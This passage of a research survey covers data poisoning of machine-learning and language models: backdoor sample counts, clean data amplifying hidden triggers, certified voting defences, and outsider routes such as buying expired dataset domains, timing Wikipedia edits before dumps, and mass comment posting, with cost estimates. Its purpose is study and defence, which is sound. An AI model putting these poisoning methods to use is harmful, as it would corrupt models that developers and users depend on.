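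None of these experiments combines all the conditions that a developer of a large model would want to know about. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data at pretraining scale, but they used simple behaviours and no realistic later training. Hu and colleagues tested a dangerous behaviour through the whole training pipeline, but with only one size of corpus. The largest model that either group trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples needed for a complex behaviour that must survive everything the developer does afterwards may still grow with the corpus.

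### When the share matters

An attacker may want to make the model worse rather than plant a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by pretraining pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted, then comparing their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law in the poison rate ε, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length.

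In theory, a should be 2. Training brings a model to a minimum of its loss. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth minimum allows only whole-number exponents, so some part of this argument must fail in real training. They suggest the reason is that much of the signal in natural data comes from rare examples. In a simplified model with that property, they get two exponents. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is q/(q + 2), where a smaller q means that extreme examples are more common. If the number of examples grows large first, it is 2 − 2/q. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.3.

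If the exponent is positive, a fixed number of documents does less harm as the corpus grows. Putting the same 250 documents into 260 billion tokens instead of 12 billion lowers the poison rate nearly 22-fold. If the constants did not change, the damage to clean performance would fall about 6-fold with an exponent of 0.6 and about 470-fold with an exponent of 2. This does not contradict the finding on backdoors, because Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoor success. They also used larger poison rates than the backdoor studies because they wanted visible damage overall.

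The SpamBayes filter shows why the choice between a fraction and a number might depend on the attacker's goal. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails in a dataset of 10,000 raised the spam score of an ordinary word to 0.83. In a dataset ten times as large, with the word equally common, the same 101 emails raise the score to only about 0.36, and reaching 0.83 takes about 1,010. This attack therefore depends on the fraction of emails the attacker controls. If the attacker instead chooses a word that no legitimate email contains, its raw score is 1 after a single attack email, however large the dataset is. SpamBayes does discount words it has seldom seen, but the discount depends on the number of emails that contain the word, not on the size of the dataset.

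Clean data contains no examples of what should follow a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison. Every clean document contributes to a model's general quality, so adding clean data does more to counteract an attack on that. A false belief is probably somewhere in between. Someone who wants a model to say that California is larger than Texas competes with the pages that say otherwise, so the amount of poison may need to be compared with those pages rather than with the whole corpus. Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs of this kind, but only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Some developers use preference ratings to teach a model what people like. The fraction poisoned may matter more there too, since an earlier attack on such ratings failed when less than about 5% of them were poisoned.

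### Clean data that helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where clean data strengthens the poison, whereas the argument so far assumes that it either dilutes the poison or has no effect. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to reply only in German, then had it answer requests from a user called Michael with lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never replied in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

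Longer training did not cause the German replies. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 poisoned lists produced none, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced them at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German replies was zero when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 600 requests from Michael, answered with bird names that went out of use long ago. The model then took on a 19th-century manner in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from other people, answered with modern names, the rate rose to 71.9%. A small classifier of handwritten digits was trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and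 the wrong label 7. It then read 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalizing large weights. Their model has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and another for the trigger, the name Michael. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data do not determine which one predicts the German. The task feature is much larger, so a small weight on it fits the data, and the penalty favours small weights. In an ordinary chat the task is absent, so the German never appears. Clean lists, which have the task feature but no German, push the task's weight down, and the regression puts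 weight on the name instead.

The fraction of the trait that then appears in a chat with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which here runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty holds down the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 0.76. Unlimited clean data would give 1/(1 + c/n_p), or 0.77, so the poison count still sets the ceiling. In the experiments, too, 100,000 clean lists could not make up for having fewer than about 500 poisoned ones.

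Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to show the shape of the curves, so the match with 72% is not evidence for their formula. For a fixed total and perfectly matched clean data, the formula predicts a peak at about half poison. The German experiment peaked at 30%, although the position of the peak varied between repeated experiments. The formula cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also omits the effect of the training algorithm, even though the backdoor did not form when Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent. They worked almost entirely with two small language models, updated only a small set of added weights, and did not test pretraining.

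The kind of clean data mattered as much as the amount. When general instructions replaced all of the clean lists, the German replies disappeared. Souly and colleagues saw no such boost, perhaps because their clean data was general text and their poisoned documents displayed the target behaviour openly. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning on it alone could find it harmless, then activate the hidden behaviour by adding clean data of the same type.

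### Guarantees are stated as counts

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer to a given input. The budget is usually a count. For example, in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) let the attacker modify up to n samples. They write the entire training run as a single optimization problem, whose solution gives the worst possible attack. The method works for small models, and each result holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

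Voting scales further, as in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function, a fixed calculation on an example's content, assigns each example to a part, so inserting one doesn't move the others. Each inserted or deleted example therefore affects only one part, and so only one model and one vote.

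Suppose there are 1,200 models, of which 701 vote for the first answer, 400 for the second and 99 for others. The attacker's best move is to switch a vote from the first answer to the second, which narrows the gap of 301 by two. After 150 insertions or deletions, each in a different part of the data, the first answer still wins by 551 to 550, but one more could make it lose by 550 to 551. The guarantee for this input therefore covers 150 insertions or deletions, whatever the examples contain. Replacing an example takes a deletion and an insertion, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 75 replacements. On one image task, *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports guarantees against more than 500 insertions or deletions for at least half of the test images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens such guarantees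 by training several models on each example.

The count in a guarantee still grows with the dataset. If each model needs n examples to learn the task, a set of N examples supports about N/n models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples. In the example above, a training set of 60,000 would give each model 50 examples. With 600,000 examples there could be 12,000 models, and the same proportions of votes would give a guarantee ten times as large, about 1,500 examples. Both guarantees cover about 0.25% of the data. With voting, a larger dataset therefore protects against a larger number of poisoned examples, an effect Souly and colleagues did not find in ordinary training.

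This defense is impractical for language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the model that the 250 documents compromised.

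## How much of a web-scale training corpus can an outsider control?

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training set, and measures the damage. Souly and colleagues, for example, mixed their 250 poisoned documents into the data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get a poisoned example into a web-scale dataset. They found two ways to do it, one for datasets that only list web addresses and another for datasets built from scheduled copies of a website.

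### Buying addresses that a dataset lists

LAION-400M, like many image datasets, is distributed as a list of web addresses with captions, about 400 million in all. This spares the publisher the storage costs and the privacy and copyright problems of distributing the images, but everyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address.

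*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports lookups of every domain in ten datasets, made from two data centres in May 2022 and again that August. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough for 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. An updated table covers 13 datasets and gives lower bounds of 0.01% to 0.61% for $1,000. These figures describe 2022 and 2023, and domains continually lapse and change hands. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but 0.1% of COYO-700M was for sale for $1,000 on the day of its release, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

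Controlling a web address helps an attacker only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error for every image request, and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset and at least half of its requests were for those images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

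Someone who buys a domain can replace the images it hosts but not their captions, which stay in the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose images whose captions already suited the attack. To make a model mistake an unrelated image for an apple, they took 1,000 entries with "apple" in the caption and replaced each image with the unrelated one. They did this in their own copy of LAION-400M, where 1,000 images are 0.00025% of the data. The trained model gave the intended wrong label for six of ten target images. In a similar test, nine of ten harmless images set off a filter for sexual content.

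"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also looked for signs that someone had already replaced images this way, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. It found none in LAION-400M and one in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. That domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, prevents this attack if the publisher lists one for each image and the downloader checks it. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the traffic to their domains. However, the check also rejects many images that have changed harmlessly, because websites resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only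 1.1 million matched their original hashes. LAION-400M's publishers made the hashes optional for this reason, and three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release have none. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them.

### Editing a page just before the copy

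A developer who trains on stored copies of pages avoids this problem, because the text can't change after it is copied. But an attacker can still try to have malicious text on a page when it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a full copy of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that copy, even if it is undone a minute later.

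That moment is predictable. Several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady speed, and the whole job takes nearly a day. If t₀ is the time when the current copy starts, an article's turn comes at about

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′),

where t′ and t₀′ are the corresponding times for the previous copy. Wikipedia announces the start times, and an attacker can estimate t′ from the public record of edits, since each edit either made it into the previous copy or didn't. Carlini and colleagues could place most articles to within about an hour, allowing for both sources of error, and about 32% of reversions take longer than that. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits, timed this way, would end up in the copy. They made no edits themselves and worked from 18 months of past ones. The estimate assumes a single try per article, which makes it cautious, but it ignores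 Wikipedia's blocks and limits on editing, which would stop anyone from trying this on millions of articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

The 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison has become a smaller share of training corpora as the corpora have grown. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, an early open dataset for language models, so the attacker could poison about 0.1% of that dataset, the rate that Zhang and colleagues assumed for their pretraining experiments. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, Wikipedia is 0.067% of the documents, so the attacker could poison about 0.004%. The comparison is rough, since the Pile figure is probably a share of the text and not of the documents. Corpus growth matters less to an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents.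 Getting 250 poisoned articles into one copy of Wikipedia would take about 3,850 well-timed edits, if the attacker's accounts were not blocked first.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% of them would be safe from an edit that volunteers catch in the average time. If it held each copy back for a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections, it would catch about 90% of the edits that somebody eventually reverts, compared with 50% if it waited only five minutes. The paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

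### The chance that a comment survives

Wikipedia and lists of image addresses are known targets. Most pretraining text comes from ordinary pages all over the web, and an outsider does not know which ones a developer will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their attacker leaves comments under other people's pages with automated software. The attacker cannot see the developer's code, data or crawling plans, but can run the filtering tools that open projects publish. The chance that a page ends up in the corpus with the planted comment in it is a product of three terms:

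P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

To estimate the first term, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from the December 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open text corpora draw from. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. To estimate the second, they replaced the real comments in the stored copies of those pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to turn web pages into plain text. The planted comment remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

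The last term, the share of pages that pass the filters, is the smallest. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving about 5.5% of the original pages. The filters removed most pages for reasons other than the poison, since only 7.2% got through when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. The main obstacle is that most pages with comments are not pages that developers want. This may also be why it didn't help to have a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds using the filter results as feedback.

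The product of the three terms, P(include), is about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents has to try n/P(include) pages, which is roughly 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this easily achievable with automated commenting, and give a range of 100,000 to a million pages to allow for a lower chance of inclusion.

The 190,000 pages include those without a comment section. An attacker who skips those pages needs to post only about 6,300 comments, since 250/(0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who uses only that 23% still posts about 6,300 comments but has to search about 820,000 pages.

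To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own default installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. Real sites have spam filters and moderators, which the formula leaves out, so the attacker's true odds are probably worse. Common Crawl had already collected the sampled pages, but it may not collect them again after an attacker posts there. The 5.5% also comes from a single open pipeline, while commercial developers run their own crawlers with unpublished filters.

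Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens in the middle of someone else's page. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on strangers' pages doesn't work as a way to get text into a training corpus. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before the advertising software has run. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, they found no text advertisements, and nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. They then opened 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, which does load the advertisements. Three quarters of the slots became sealed frames that hide their contents from the surrounding page, and the few that left readable text contained only automatic link suggestions or stray code.

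Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, and what survived depended on the attack:

| Planted material | Pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
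| Trigger phrase attached to that harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | 1.0% |

The 250-document result is for poisoned documents that contain a trigger followed by gibberish. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need about 80 times as many comments for the same number to survive. Rewriting helps much less against an attacker who only wants to spread a claim, because a good paraphrase keeps it.

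### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues therefore tested claims by writing short exchanges that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, mixing them into pretraining data at a known rate, and training models of five sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning, which here means supervised fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

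| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning and the largest about 14%. The two largest models still shifted by one to three points, measured on 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, and some of that may be noise. The poison in the table imitated a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. Exchanges without speaker labels worked equally well before tuning (+18.2 points in the largest model) but had no effect after it (−0.3). Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs that outlasted later training in larger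 models, so it is not settled that tuning removes them.

These models also help show whether poison is better measured as a share of the training data or as a number of tokens. Each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data is 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data is about 284,000. The shifts before tuning were 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively, although the poison rates differ tenfold. For these claims, at least, the token count seems to predict the effect better than the share does. Still, at 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens would require about 5,700 surviving comments, and by the inclusion formula an attacker would have to post more than 140,000 to get that many.

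Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. To poison that many documents, an attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments, and the poison would still make up a much smaller share of the tokens. A 50-token comment on a 1,000-token page is 5% of the text, so at that ratio, poison in 0.13% of documents would make up less than 0.01% of the tokens.

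### Attempts to seed training data

Several groups have tried to get large amounts of their text into AI systems. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a language model for European languages, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites. Meduza (2025) reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI models rather than human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

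Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so that figure doesn't show that the articles ever reached a training set. An article can affect answers through training only if it survives collection and filtering and its influence lasts through all later training until a new model comes out. With live search, it only has to come up for the right question, which can happen within days, and the effect ends when the page drops out of the results. Asking a model the same question with its search tool switched off would help to tell the two apart.

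Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, using 416 answers that four chatbots gave to 13 questions in April 2025. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim they were asked about, and 8% cited a Pravda site, in most cases with some caution about it. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers conclude that the cause was a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, and that there was little sign of successful manipulation. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their sample is small and entirely in English. Citation counts also cannot detect false claims learned in training, because a model repeats those without a link, so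 the low rate of support for the claims is better evidence on that point.

Later studies also point to search. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on poorly covered topics, where bad sources easily fill the gap. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure did not rise before the election, so the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants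 choose sources.

Activists have also tried to poison training data. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, notes that it is unclear how many will take part or whether developers can filter the code out. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was also an effect of live search rather than training data.

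The best evidence that outsiders can affect a model through its training data concerns text that governments were publishing anyway. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state-coordinated media in open training corpora and found that further pretraining on it made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. They conclude from six studies, including tests of commercial models in 2023 and 2024, that government control of the media already affects what language models write. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated part of the work on newer models and found that they complete memorised phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

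A government can supply a large share of the text in a small language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, an audit of FineWeb, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. State media, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Within the English state media text, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under an older classification of the outlets. Much of the latest rise occurred because independent publishers had begun to block crawlers, while the controlled outlets mostly hadn't. Developers can counter this by filtering their training data, as TildeOpen's did to remove Russian state propaganda.

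None of these groups could see what happened to its text. The buyer of an expired domain can at least see requests in the logs, as Carlini and colleagues did. Someone who posts comments or publishes articles gets no such sign. They have to wait for a new model to test whether the text had any effect, and may then be unable to tell whether the model learned it in training or found it through search.

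The odds are also less dependable than a percentage makes them look. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker who posts 6,300 comments can expect about 250 to survive. If each comment's survival were independent of the others', the number would rarely fall outside 220 to 280, but the same extraction program and filters process all of them, so the outcomes are linked. For example, a developer who adopted one of the defences Graf and colleagues suggest, stripping out comments before extracting a page's text, would cut the 250 to zero, probably without the attacker learning why.

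## Does it matter whether the attacker controls labels, inputs or both?

An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace a picture but not its caption, while one who posts a comment controls all of its text. Counting poisoned examples does not capture this difference. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by whether they can change an example's label, its features (the input part) or both.

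### One filter, one altered email

Suppose a spam filter classifies emails only by how many links they contain. Its training set has four legitimate emails, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 links, and four spam emails, with 7, 8, 8 and 9. The filter averages the link counts in each class and puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages. A human reviewer reads and labels the emails, and tolerates up to six links in a message that otherwise looks legitimate. The attacker controls one of the eight examples.

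| Attacker controls | Change to one example | Average links, legitimate | Average links, spam | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Label only | Relabels the 9-link spam as legitimate | 2.6 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Input only | Adds five links to a legitimate email that had one | 2.25 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Both | Puts 20 links in that email and keeps the label "legitimate" | 5.75 | 8 | 6.9 |

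After any of these changes, spam with five links gets through. Spam with six links gets through only if the attacker controls both labels and features. An attacker who controls only labels has to work with emails that already exist, and one who controls only features has to stop at six links, because the reviewer would label a message with seven links as spam.

An attack that changes only the labels is called label flipping, and groups of spammers did this when they reported spam to Gmail as "not spam". An attacker who controls both inputs and labels can use an even simpler method, which *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes as a one-shot attack. The attacker adds the item that the model should get wrong to the training data, with the wrong label, and the model memorizes it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà,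 Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, reports a real case in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search.

However, wrong labels can reveal an attack. Anyone who looked at those pictures and their tags would have seen the problem. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that a defender who notices poisoning may discard the whole training set, so an attacker may do better to alter more examples by smaller amounts. An attacker who could change labels may therefore prefer to leave them alone.

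### Poison with the right label

A clean-label attack works without control of the labels. It succeeds in the toy example because the reviewer reads the message while the filter counts links, so the attacker can change the link count without changing the label the reviewer assigns. Image classifiers have a similar mismatch, since a person sees a dog while the network decides from a long list of numbers it computes from the pixels.

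Shafahi and colleagues exploit the gap with two pictures. The target t is the picture that the attacker wants misclassified, say a particular fish. The base b is an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to choose, say a dog. The poison p is the solution of

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which the last layer turns into a decision. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish as the network represents it. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and β sets the balance. The optimization alternates between a step that reduces the first term and a step back towards the dog picture.

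A reviewer correctly labels the result "dog". But the network represents it almost exactly like the fish, so training the network to classify it as a dog moves the boundary between the classes and puts the fish on the dog side. The fish itself is never in the training set.

In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer on 900 dog pictures, 900 fish pictures and one poisoned picture. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They attribute the 100% success rate partly to the setup, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than examples to fit (1,801), which guaranteed that it would memorize the poisoned picture.

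The first drawback of giving up the labels is that the attacker has to know more. To compute f, the attacker needs the victim's network and its weights, though not the training data. That is plausible when the victim builds on a public network and much less so otherwise. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that different networks represent the same picture differently, which is a problem for an attacker who has to guess the victim's network, so it crafts poison against several networks at once. The attacker also has to know in advance which picture the victim will classify.

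The attack is also weaker when all the layers of a network are trained. When Shafahi and colleagues tried this, a single poisoned picture failed because the early layers learned to tell the poison from the target again. They then used 50 poisoned pictures made from different bases, each with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs.

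Later attacks are stronger, but their average success rates overstate how well they work on hard targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient matching, which makes the poison push the model's weights in the direction that a mislabeled target would have pushed them. With 1% of the training set poisoned, it succeeded in 78.94% of attempts on 100 airplane pictures. The rate was 47.28% on the 50 airplanes that clean models classified most reliably and 93.83% on the 50 they classified least reliably. These tests assume the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues report that performance drops severely when the attacker has to substitute another model for the victim's.

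### When text is its own label

Language models in pretraining have no reviewer. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimizes

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

with i running from 2 to n. Each token is first the target that the model should predict and then part of the input for every later prediction. Whoever writes a document therefore has both label control and feature control over it, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents relied on both. A commenter's control is a little narrower. The article above the comment is input that somebody else wrote, and the attacker sets the targets only from the first word of the comment onwards.

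Models that learn from pictures and captions fall in between. A contrastive image-text model such as OpenAI's CLIP uses one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a picture, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so the captions serve as labels.

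Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, assume an attacker who supplies both picture and caption. To make a model classify an unrelated picture as a basketball, they pair that picture with several captions that mention basketball. Three such pairs in a dataset of 3 million fooled 40% of the models they trained, and 15 in a dataset of 15 million fooled 20%. For a backdoor, they add the same small patch to many different pictures. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, or about 300 pairs, gave a 50% success rate. They say clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers usually poison around 1% of the data.

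A caption constrains the model less than a class label does. A classifier can fit a wrong label only by changing how it represents the image. A contrastive model can also fit a wrong image-caption pair by changing how it represents the caption, which doesn't help this attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore pair the image with a set of different captions, because it is easier for the model to change its representation of one image than of all those captions.

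An attacker who buys domains can't write new captions and has to choose from existing ones. Carlini and colleagues could therefore target only classes named in the captions of images at addresses they could buy for $1,000, though a list of 400 million captioned images includes plenty of these. They used 1,000 pictures per target, while Carlini and Terzis needed only three image-caption pairs. Losing control of the captions doesn't by itself explain the difference, because the dataset was also over 100 times larger and the model was different. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence for models trained on captioned images, is tested against attackers who can change captions and attackers who can't. Most of the attacks add a trigger to 1,500 pictures and replace their captions, but one, the label-consistent attack, keeps the original captions.

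### Where somebody else still sets the target

Outside raw pretraining text, different people often control the inputs and the labels. Reviewers label pictures, and antivirus companies label the programs used to train malware detectors. When a model rewrites web text before training, its output supplies the words to be predicted, which is why rewriting removed nearly all of Graf and colleagues' triggers but left most of their brand claims.

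Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, separates labels from inputs more cleanly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used an on-policy version, in which the student continues a piece of text and training moves it towards the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position in that continuation. Each prompt was the first 64 tokens of a document from the Pile, so the document's author supplied a little of the input and none of the targets.

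| Training data | Who sets the input | Who sets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled pictures or programs | Whoever supplies the item | Reviewer or outside labeling service |
| Raw web text | Author | Author |
| Listed pictures with stored captions | Whoever holds the address at download | Author of the page when the list was made |
| Web text that a model has rewritten | Rewriting model, following the author's content | Rewriting model |
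| Collected questions with new answers | Author of the question | Answering model |
| On-policy distillation | Author of the prompt, then the student | Teacher |

### Targets that look harmless

An author who loses control of the targets loses much of their power. Whoever gains that control may be able to misuse it without being noticed, as research on subliminal learning suggests. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, and it is also behind Clarke and colleagues' German number lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. A student model trained on the remaining lists, without the instruction, sometimes names cats when asked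 for its favourite animal.

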